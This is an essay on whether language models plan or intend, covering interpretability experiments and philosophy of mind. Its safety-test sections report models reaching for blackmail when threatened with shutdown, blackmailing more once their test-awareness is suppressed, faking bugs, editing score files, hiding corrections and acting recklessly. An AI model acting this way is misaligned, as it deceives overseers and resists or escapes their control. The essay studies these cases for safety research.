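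This example is also a single couplet. Gurnee and colleagues tested the same kind of swap more widely on factual questions. For example, they asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such questions, the swap produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These are causal tests on large models, but "spider" is an intermediate step toward an answer, not a future outcome that guides the steps before it.

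In a broader intervention, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. Sonnet 4.5 still classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its sonnets became worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Its translations and summaries also got much worse, so the effect isn't specific to rhyme. On mathematical word problems, the model coped much better when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once. The researchers suggest that the written steps replace what the model would otherwise have to hold internally. If so, latent plans should matter most when a model has to answer without writing out its reasoning.

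Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat these tests on Claude, but the researchers have released their code, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

### Choices that come before the answer

Some J-lens results show a model committing to an answer early. In seven prompts, the user asked the model to think of something, such as an animal, without naming it yet. The model's eventual answer was already at or near the top of the J-lens ranking while the model was reading the request. In the corresponding base model, which had not been trained as an assistant, the answer usually ranked that high only when the model began to respond.

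Swaps show that such a state can determine the answer. When Sonnet 4.5 had thought of soccer, swapping "Soccer" for "Rugby" in that state made it say rugby. Across 14 categories, this kind of swap moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. This is at most forward planning. Backward planning can't appear in this task because the model doesn't have to choose any earlier words to prepare for the answer.

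In another experiment, the prompt gave the model a series of choices between A and B, ending in A, and said the last outcome had made it happy or sad. The model had to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch, then answer with one letter. The J-lens showed words like "repeat" after a happy outcome and words like "switch" after a sad one. Swapping the directions for these two sets of words reversed the choice in both cases. The prompt named both strategies, but the J-lens strongly showed only the appropriate one, so the words weren't just copied from the prompt.

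Gurnee and colleagues call this a "plan swap", but "repeat" specifies an action, like an internal command to turn left in a maze. A simple rule, "repeat after happy, switch after sad", would explain the result without any representation of the next choice's outcome. Researchers could test for such a representation by telling the model that the same choice will now have the opposite effect and seeing whether its strategy changes.

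### Reading intentions during safety tests

The same paper applies the J-lens to scenarios from Anthropic's safety tests. In one, Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. The J-lens showed "leverage" and the first part of "blackmail" as the model read about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" when it reached the announcement of the shutdown. Just before the model replied, the J-lens showed "leverage", "threatening", "murder" and "solution". The researchers interpret this as the model considering coercion.

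The words don't show whether the model intended blackmail, since a reader who understood the emails would also think of blackmail without intending it. The J-lens lists words without the relations between them, as the researchers acknowledge, and a plan depends on who does what to whom. A related tool that produces phrases gave "blackmail him by revealing" from Haiku 4.5's activations at the end of one email. But according to the researchers, the tool's phrases sometimes predict the coming text and sometimes comment on the situation, so this one could be a comment.

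The interventions in this scenario instead tested whether the model behaved well partly because it suspected a test. The J-lens also showed words like "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers suppressed a group of these words, the share of responses in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. So the model's view of the situation affected what it did, but nobody suppressed "leverage" to see whether the blackmail attempts would stop.

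Four cases from tests of Claude Opus 4.6 rest on readings alone.

| What the model did | Words the J-lens showed | When they appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to find a bug, then inserted one to present as a discovery | "panic", "fake" | As it changed course, and on the verb "add", before its text mentioned deception |
| Edited a score file instead of improving the system | "manipulation", "realistic" | While it typed the false values, and in the sentence where it decided to edit |
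| Replaced a tool's wrong answer with the right one without saying so | "hiding", "secret" | Before the tool had answered, and just after |
| Had a second agent approve its action, then treated the approval as a person's | "fake", "fraud", "unsafe" | While it wrote the message, and as it acted |

In the third case, "hiding" appeared before there was a wrong answer to hide. Gurnee and colleagues attribute it to the model's instructions, which described tool calls as private, so a word that looks suspicious can have a harmless explanation. The first case is better evidence of a plan because "fake" came before the act it described. Researchers could test whether it was part of a plan by suppressing "fake" at the word "add" and checking whether the model still inserts the bug.

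The J-lens can also display a word that the model isn't using. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish that never named the language. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often whatever the task was. Swapping it for "French" changed the answer when the model had to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it. When the model had to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish despite the swap. The absence of a word is just as inconclusive, because a well-practised behaviour may not involve the directions the J-lens reads.

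Training can also put suspicious words into a model's activations before it has learned the behaviour. In a model that other researchers had deliberately taught to cheat on coding tasks, words like "fake" and "secretly" appeared at the start of replies to ordinary coding requests. They were already there after the model had trained on documents about cheating, before the reinforcement learning that taught it to cheat. The words may therefore reflect the documents and not an intention to cheat. (The J-lens also showed "reward" and "bias" in the model with the hidden objective, even on a multiplication problem.)

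### Principles that change behaviour

A training experiment gives better evidence that a standing internal state guides what a model does. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Haiku 4.5 mid-task, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on reflections that applied ethical principles to the task. They then tested it without interruptions on 27 transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug, and asked for a progress report. The average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 for admitting the invention to 1 for presenting the bug as real.

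Words like "ethical" and "honestly" had become more prominent in the J-lens. When the researchers suppressed 176 such words, the trained model's score rose to 0.22, while the untrained model's stayed at 0.25. The new states therefore caused most of the improvement. On a second test with 100 role-plays, the same kind of suppression undid only part of the gain. It also made the untrained model more deceptive, so some of its effect on that test was unrelated to the training.

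These states affect different kinds of behaviour, as a goal would. But "honest" describes how to act in any situation, and the experiment doesn't show the model choosing steps because they lead to a particular outcome. The model may have learned a broad association between such situations and candid replies.

### Awareness in system cards

Developers also describe their models' internal states in system cards, which report their tests of a new model. In the 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic writes that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions "in service of a user's goals". Anthropic adds that, according to interpretability analyses, the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive.

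The goals in this sentence are the user's, so the card attributes awareness to the model but no goal of its own. The evidence for awareness comes from the model's internal states, and the evidence for recklessness from its behaviour. A state that represents "this is against the rules" could restrain the action, help the model conceal it, or have no effect, just as the representation of "Spanish" had no effect on the continued passage.

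Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports "no new concerning alignment properties". This is a judgement about risk, and a model could plan constantly without raising new concerns.

The natural next step for Mythos 5 would be to suppress the state that represents transgression while the model works on tasks that invite reckless shortcuts. If the model then took more reckless actions, that would suggest the state had been restraining it. If it took as many as before, the state would more likely describe the action without affecting whether the model takes it, provided the researchers had suppressed the right direction.

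## From a planning mechanism to a model that plans and intends

People who describe AI systems often move from what one part of a network does to what the whole model plans or intends. For the carrot couplet, the full inference goes like this:

1. Features at the line break represent "rabbit" and shape the words that lead up to it.
2. Therefore Claude 3.5 Haiku planned to end the line with "rabbit".
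3. Therefore Claude 3.5 Haiku intended to end the line with "rabbit".

Each "therefore" needs another premise, because what is true of a part may not be true of the whole. For example, an aeroplane burns fuel if its engines do, but it doesn't spin just because its turbines do.

Three premises could help fill the gaps. The first is control, meaning that the mechanism determines what the model writes and doesn't just contribute to it. The second is integration, meaning that the model's other processes can use the represented outcome, for example to answer a question about the line. The third is persistence, meaning that the commitment lasts while the model works towards the outcome and survives small disturbances. Philosophers disagree about which of these matter, and some think that no fact about a mechanism could show that a model intends anything.

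### Explaining a model and explaining its parts

In *Content and Consciousness* (1969), Daniel Dennett distinguished personal explanations, which are about people and what they feel and do, from sub-personal ones, which are about brains and events in the nervous system. Drayson (2012) argues in *The uses and abuses of the personal/subpersonal distinction* that Dennett was distinguishing two kinds of explanation, not two kinds of mental state.

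On this account, a personal explanation cites earlier events, often beliefs and desires. We say that someone went to the kitchen because they wanted a drink, much as we say that a window broke because someone threw a stone. A sub-personal explanation explains an ability by describing the simpler abilities of the parts, much as the molecular structure of glass explains how it shatters.

The attribution graph for the couplet supports a sub-personal explanation. Some features respond to the sound of "grab it", others represent words with that sound, and others are active before comparisons. None of them can write a couplet. If one could, the explanation would have to account for that feature's ability too. As Drayson recounts, the psychologist Fred Attneave pointed out in 1961 that this regress is harmless if each part can do less than the whole.

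Researchers can therefore say that part of a network plans without saying anything about the whole model. To conclude that the model itself plans or intends, they need a theory of what mental states are, for example that to intend something is to be in a certain computational state. The philosopher William Lycan held a theory of this type, and he was clear that it didn't follow merely from explaining a system by its parts.

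Some explanations are hard to classify in Drayson's way. For example, "The 'rabbit' features made the model write 'like'" cites an earlier event, as a personal explanation does, but it is about a part of the model. Dänzer proposes in *Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited* that we classify an explanation by the statements it contains, which would make this one sub-personal.

Drayson also discusses a distinction Stephen Stich drew in 1978 that helps explain integration. People can use their beliefs in reasoning and speech, but they can't use the information their visual system relies on to find the edges of objects. That information stays isolated in a special-purpose system. Claude 3.5 Haiku's method of adding two numbers seems similarly isolated, since the model describes the schoolbook method instead when asked how it got the answer.

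Researchers could test whether "rabbit" is isolated too. They could stop the model at the line break and ask it which word the next line will end with, then ask again after replacing the "rabbit" features with "green". If both the answer and the line changed to "green", the model would be using the same state to write the line and to report on it.

### The objection that only wholes have plans

The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker think it makes no sense to say that a brain thinks, knows or wants something. They call this the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. In *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* (2006), they point out that an aeroplane flies but its engines don't, even though flying is a wholly mechanical process.

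They argue that behavior is what entitles us to use psychological words. If a small girl sees the cat run under the sofa and toddles over to look for it, we can say she thinks the cat is there. A part of her brain can't toddle over, look under the sofa or seem puzzled when the cat is gone, so nothing it does could count as showing even a rudimentary belief.

Dennett agrees that parts of the brain don't have full beliefs, but he thinks some of them do things similar enough to guessing and deciding to justify stretching those words to cover them. Bennett and Hacker reply that nobody knows what would follow from a half-belief like this, including whether it would give that part of the brain a reason to act or only a sort of reason.

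Their objection applies directly to the claim that a feature plans a rhyme. They would also reject the claim that the whole model plans one, because they think computers don't literally remember or calculate. They say that attributing psychological properties to a computer is a mistake, though a different one from attributing them to a part.

However, Bennett and Hacker accept that scientists can introduce new concepts. The technical sense of "planning" is one, and researchers can test whether it applies to part of a network. The objection applies when someone shows that part of a network plans in this sense and then draws conclusions that depend on the ordinary sense, such as that the model made up its mind. *The Nonsense View*, a book chapter about the dispute, goes further and argues that the objection fails by Bennett and Hacker's own standards.

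The objection is also weaker against a whole AI agent than against a feature. An agent that expects a file to be in one folder, doesn't find it there and searches the others behaves similarly to the child who looks under the sofa.

### When internal states are what matters

Representationalists, such as the philosopher Jerry Fodor, think that a belief or an intention is an internal state with the right content and the right causal role. This view gives the most support to the inference from a planning mechanism to a model that plans and intends, because interpretability researchers look for states with content and a causal role.

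Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models meet the main conditions that philosophers have set for representation. The models' internal states carry information about the world, cause behaviour, support reasoning and mirror the structure of what they represent. Training also selects for these states, somewhat as evolution selects for useful traits.

But Goldstein and Levinstein think that beliefs and desires require robust dispositions to act as well as representations, and they leave open whether language models have such dispositions. They find the behaviour of models in strategic games and of coding agents suggestive, but not decisive. In their view, the most serious reason for doubt may be that a small change in the wording of a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour. An internal state that guides behaviour under one wording and not under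 another may not play the role of a belief or desire. Even so, they think representationalists will be able to settle the question more easily than people who rely on behaviour, because researchers have complete access to a model's internal states.

*Are language models rational?* (2024) adds that even a mind with beliefs has representations that aren't beliefs. A belief is defective if it isn't true, and a state that isn't subject to this standard isn't a belief. Similarly, an intention fails if the agent doesn't carry it out, whereas a forecast of the rhyme would be wrong if the rhyme didn't appear.

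The clearest case for representationalists is an agent that keeps its plans as text. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that language agents whose beliefs and desires are sentences in a memory file are hard to deny beliefs and desires in Fodor's sense. Researchers can test whether such a sentence controls the agent by editing it. If the file says "fix the login page first" and a researcher changes "login" to "search", an agent that follows its plan should start with the search page. If the agent still starts with the login page, it wrote the plan but isn't using it.

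### When patterns in behaviour are what matters

Interpretationists think that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if attributing them to it best explains its behaviour. Dennett defended a view of this kind in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). Lederman and Mahowald explain in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) that the view requires only the right patterns in the system's behaviour as a whole, so no particular internal state has to correspond to an intention.

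Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows a shorter description than a list of every detail. Suppose a network moves through 1,000 known mazes, taking 10 steps in each, and each step can go in four directions. A list of its moves takes 2 bits per step, or 20,000 bits. Suppose also that "it takes the shortest route to the cheese" takes 100 bits to state and is right in all but 30 mazes. Each exception takes about 10 bits to identify the maze and 20 to list the moves, or about 900 bits for all 30. The whole description is then about 1,000 bits, one twentieth the length of the list. On this basis, an interpretationist could say that the network wants the cheese, without looking inside it.

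The strongest reason to accept this view is that we already attribute intentions this way. People explained one another's actions by intentions long before anyone knew about neurons, and we wouldn't stop if neuroscientists found an unexpected mechanism.

For interpretationists, the best evidence of intentions in language models comes from agents that carry out long tasks. Goldstein and Levinstein describe coding agents that break an objective into smaller ones, write and test code across several files, and try something else when a plan fails. They list three complications. The user usually sets the goal, many agents start each session with no memory of earlier ones, and the agent's behaviour may come from a patchwork of influences (training, system prompt and user instructions) with no clear order of priority.

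They also consider two replies to the worry that models behave too differently from one prompt to another to have goals. Each session might create a separate agent with its own goals, so the agent in a chess session would want to win, while the agent in a poetry session would have no goals about chess. Alternatively, one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain the model's behavior in every session.

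On this view, a planning mechanism is neither necessary nor sufficient for an intention, but it can be evidence about which patterns of behaviour will continue in untested cases. If the maze network has only been run on mazes with the cheese in the top right-hand corner, "it goes to the cheese" and "it goes to the corner" describe its behaviour equally well. Finding channels that track the cheese and guide the route would support the first description, while finding that the cheese's position doesn't affect the route would rule it out.

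### Testing which outcomes an agent acts for

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention by what would make an agent's action unnecessary. An agent that takes action a intends an outcome o if some other action a′ would have been at least as good for the agent had o been guaranteed. In symbols, where U measures what the agent values,

E[U | a] ≤ E[U | a′, with o guaranteed].

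In their example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. Suppose she values the growth at 5 and the effort of watering at −1, so watering is worth 4 to her and not watering is worth 0. If the plants were certain to grow anyway, not watering would be worth 5 and she wouldn't water, so she intends the growth. Watering also wets the path, but if the path were certain to get wet anyway, not watering would still be worth 0 and she would still water, so the wet path is only a side effect.

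The full definition covers outcomes that an agent intends together or only in some circumstances. It also relies on the agent's beliefs, which are hard to read from a network. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a behavioural version, in which a system intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would change its behaviour. They prove that the two versions agree for a system that always acts optimally when outcomes are guaranteed in this way and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

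They apply the behavioural version to CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. Other researchers had trained one agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin in front of this agent, it kept going to the end of the level, so it wasn't aiming for the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places stopped heading for the end once it had the coin, so it did intend to get the coin.

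Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4. A user who might be having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and the model told them to call emergency services and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, the model recommended aspirin. By the behavioural definition, it had intended to get an ambulance to the user. In another test, the researchers told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting at the fruit once the user said the word, but kept hinting when the user said "apple".

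However, the definition sometimes gives an absurd result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Because GPT-4 behaved differently when the user's knowledge was guaranteed, the definition implies that it had intended the user to learn how to make C-4. The extra sentence presumably changed something else, such as how dangerous the request seemed.

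The couplet raises the same difficulty. Researchers could ask Haiku to write the second line without its last word and promise to supply a rhyme. If Haiku then stopped preparing for "rabbit", that ending would count as intended under the behavioural definition. But a system that only predicts how such a line continues would also change its words, because the promise makes "rabbit" less likely. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that, under their definition, anything that adapts may count as having intentions, and consider the definition most suitable for systems that behave like rational agents.

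In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2024), Patrick Butlin starts instead from how a system learns and chooses. He argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning can meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency. Those that also search forward using a model of their environment can do something he thinks we may reasonably call acting for reasons. This distinguishes the model-based learner in the earlier maze from the one with stored values. Claude 3.5 Haiku was trained partly by reinforcement learning, but the couplet experiment doesn't show that it compared the results of different lines. There is therefore better evidence for Butlin's stronger kind of agency in the Sokoban network than in the couplet.

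### Whether the rhyme plan is a commitment

Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) explains what an intention adds to a desire or a prediction. Suppose you decide to drive to another city tomorrow for a meeting. You treat the matter as settled unless you have a reason to reopen it. The decision also leaves you with problems to solve, such as which route to take, and rules out some options, such as lunch at home. Bratman holds that plans like this are usually incomplete and that people fill them in as they go.

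The rhyme plan has some of these features. The model fills in the plan by writing words that lead to the ending, much as you fill in yours by choosing a route. This is clearest in the cosine example, where the model chose an intermediate value that would produce the answer the user had suggested.

It is less clear that the model had settled on an ending. It had two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit", which looks more like leaning towards one than having decided on it. But a person who has decided to end a line with "rabbit" might also have "habit" in mind as a fallback, so a second candidate doesn't rule out a commitment.

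Bratman also expects an agent's plans to be consistent with one another and with the agent's beliefs. A poet who noticed that a planned ending broke the rhyme would probably reconsider it, but the model still wrote towards the injected "green". Either the model lacks this kind of check or the injection overrode it.

Stability is the hardest condition to assess, because a language model's earlier activations are preserved whether or not the model is committed to anything. The "rabbit" state at the line break stays the same while the model writes the line, even if the model stops using it. The state is evidence of a stable commitment only if later steps keep using it when something pushes the model toward a different ending, such as an unexpected word in the middle of the line. No published experiment on Haiku tests this.

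The plan could be an intention even though it is brief. A person's intention to catch a falling cup lasts less than a second.

The Sokoban network comes closer to Bratman's account. It stores moves far in advance, fills in incomplete routes, and drops ones that fail. It is less clear whether its plans constrain one another as Bratman describes, because researchers can't yet explain what makes it switch from one box to another.

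### What speakers plan without knowing it

People also prepare words without being aware of it. The linguist Victoria Fromkin collected slips of the tongue, including one in which a speaker said "a meeting arathon" instead of "an eating marathon". The "m" of "marathon" moved to the start of the previous word, so it must already have been available when the speaker began the phrase. The article also changed from "an" to "a" to suit "meeting".

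This resembles the experiments in which Qwen-3 models chose "a" or "an" to fit a noun they hadn't yet written. The speaker didn't decide on "a" and couldn't have explained how it got there, so the process that adjusts the article is sub-personal. We still say the speaker intended to talk about an eating marathon. A planning process can therefore contribute to what someone does intentionally without being one of their intentions.

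A speaker's intention concerns the message and their reason for speaking. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, holds that this intention distinguishes conversation from producing text mechanically. Our utterances come from neural mechanisms too, but we ask a question because we want to know something and believe that our listener may know it. Evidence of such an intention in a model would be a state that represents what it wants from the conversation and explains what it says. A planned article or rhyme doesn't provide that evidence.

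A poet who chooses "rabbit" first and then looks for a line to fit it plans in a fuller sense, because the poet can say what they are doing, ask a friend for help, or decide that "habit" would be better. Haiku's plan, like the poet's, involves a word that suits both the sound and the sense of the poem. But nobody has shown that the model can use its plan for anything except writing the line, so the plan may be as isolated as the speaker's choice of article.

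### The chess move the network doesn't play

In Leela's "forgotten" puzzles, a middle layer ranks the winning move first and the network plays something else. Whose plan is the winning move?

The sacrifice that the network represents isn't the whole network's plan on any of the main accounts. A representationalist would look for control over action in an intention, and the state that represents the sacrifice lacks it. An interpretationist sees a network that usually plays a quiet move in these positions, so attributing a plan to sacrifice a piece would predict the wrong move. Bratman's account requires a commitment, and the network doesn't act on one. For Ward and colleagues, an agent intends outcomes through the action it takes, and the network doesn't play the sacrifice.

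The closest human comparison is a player who sees a winning sacrifice and decides it is too risky. We would say this player found the win, because they can describe it after the game and use it in their next one. We have less reason to say this of Leela's network, because its estimate of its winning chances stays low until someone plays the move. The solution isn't integrated even with the part of the network that evaluates the position.

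The answer also depends on what we count as the system. The full engine, which adds search to the network, usually does play the winning move, so it can follow a plan that the network contains but doesn't follow. Similarly, a language model with tools and a file for notes might have intentions that the model alone doesn't.

### Who would hold the plan

If a language model does plan or intend something, there are three main candidates for what has the plan or intention. One is the network, meaning the fixed weights that serve every user. Another is a single run, meaning the activations and text the network produces in one conversation. The third is the character the model presents, such as a helpful assistant or a pirate.

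The "rabbit" plan exists in the run rather than in the weights, because the weights are the same when the model is writing a legal contract. They give the model the ability to form such a plan, as a person's memory of English gives them the ability to think of the word "rabbit".

A run doesn't have to stay on one machine. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) discusses an objection by the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who points out that a chatbot may process one step of a conversation in Vancouver and the next in Virginia. Birch concludes that no lasting companion is present, because only the written record continues.

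The written record can be enough to recover a latent plan, however. The activations at a line break depend only on the weights and the text up to that point. If a conversation moved to another data centre in the middle of the couplet, a copy of the same model would recompute the "rabbit" state from the first line, apart from small rounding differences. A "green" state injected by a researcher would be lost, because nothing in the text would produce it. The plan could also be lost if the service sent the rest of the line to a smaller model that didn't form one.

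This also limits what a model can decide silently. People can choose between two equally good options and then stick to their choice without telling anyone. *Role play with large language models* (Shanahan et al., 2023) discusses a similar case, the game in which one player thinks of an object and the other asks yes-or-no questions. A chatbot playing the game may never commit to an object, and regenerating its final answer can produce a different object that fits all its earlier replies. But more recent results on Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggest that a model can represent its choice as soon as it reads the request. Silent commitment therefore needs to be tested for in each model and task.

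The third candidate is the character. Keeling and Street argue that characters arise in the conversation between a user and a model, not inside the model. They compare this with two friends, Roberta and Callum, who play a queen and a bard in Dungeons and Dragons. Attributing beliefs and desires to the queen and the bard helps to predict the game, but those characters don't have minds, because the friends' two minds give a simpler and more robust explanation. But in a conversation with a language model, Keeling and Street think that any efficient prediction has to include the character's mental states. If interpretationism is true, this would be enough for the character to have a mind. They don't argue that interpretationism is true, and they leave open whether characters are conscious.

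In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers also rejects the abstract model and the hardware as candidates, and proposes that we talk to virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation. He describes these entities as "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires.

The network, run and character can have different plans at the same time. For example, in a story a user requests, a pirate may plan to steal a ship while the run plans how the chapter ends. Finding a state that represents the theft wouldn't show that the run was working towards a theft. If the model controls software, though, the character's plan and the run's can stop being separate. When an assistant character plans to delete a file and the software carries out its commands, the file is deleted, whether or not we think the character exists.

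The "rabbit" state belongs most naturally to the run, because it is about how a line of text ends and it lasts as long as that text is in use. To look for a plan that belongs to the character, researchers could give an agent the same task and tools under different personas. If the represented outcome changed with the persona, it would depend on the character being played. If it stayed the same under every persona, the run or the network's training would be a better explanation.

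### What each description commits a speaker to

These distinctions allow descriptions of different strengths. The table applies them to the carrot couplet.

| Description | What a speaker claims by using it | Evidence from the couplet |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes as if it had planned the rhyme | The text is what a planner might have written | Clear, but improvisation could produce the same text |
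| The model contains a mechanism that plans the rhyme | An internal state represents the ending and shapes the words before it | Good, from interventions on those features |
| The model plans the rhyme | This mechanism also controls the line that the model writes | Good on this prompt, but the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems |
| The model is trying to end the line with "rabbit" | The ending is a target that the model would pursue by another route | None yet, because nobody has published the forced-word test |
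| The model intends to end the line with "rabbit" | A run or character has settled on the ending, can use that commitment in other ways, and resists dropping it without a reason | Incomplete, and its weight depends on the theory of intention |

The weakest description is still useful when researchers can observe only behaviour, but "as if" can leave it unclear how much a speaker is claiming. Ward and colleagues complain that it is unclear what it means to say that a system acts "as if it were pursuing an incentive". Speakers can make the phrase more precise by adding a prediction, for example that the system will stop once it gets what it seems to be pursuing. The same applies to investigators' statements about the motives of AI agents.

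Saying that a model plans its rhymes is a claim about a general ability, so it needs more evidence than saying that the model planned a particular rhyme. Evidence from one couplet can support the narrower claim without supporting the general one. Claiming that the model plans its sentences, or plans in general, also requires evidence from tasks other than rhyming.

Some philosophers would refuse to use "intends" even if all these tests succeeded. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that language models can't plausibly have the kinds of intentions that would give their words literal meaning. Someone who agrees can still accept that a model contains a planning mechanism, because that claim is about causes inside the network. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats talk of what a chatbot says or wants as make-believe.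 On that view, "the model intends to rhyme" can be useful to say without being literally true.

Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, argues that the word "belief" needs fewer caveats as one moves from the bare model, which does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system, to increasingly sophisticated systems built on language models. The same is plausible for "intends". There is much more reason to use the word for an agent that keeps a goal for days, changes its methods when they fail and explains its choices accurately than for a model that completes one couplet.
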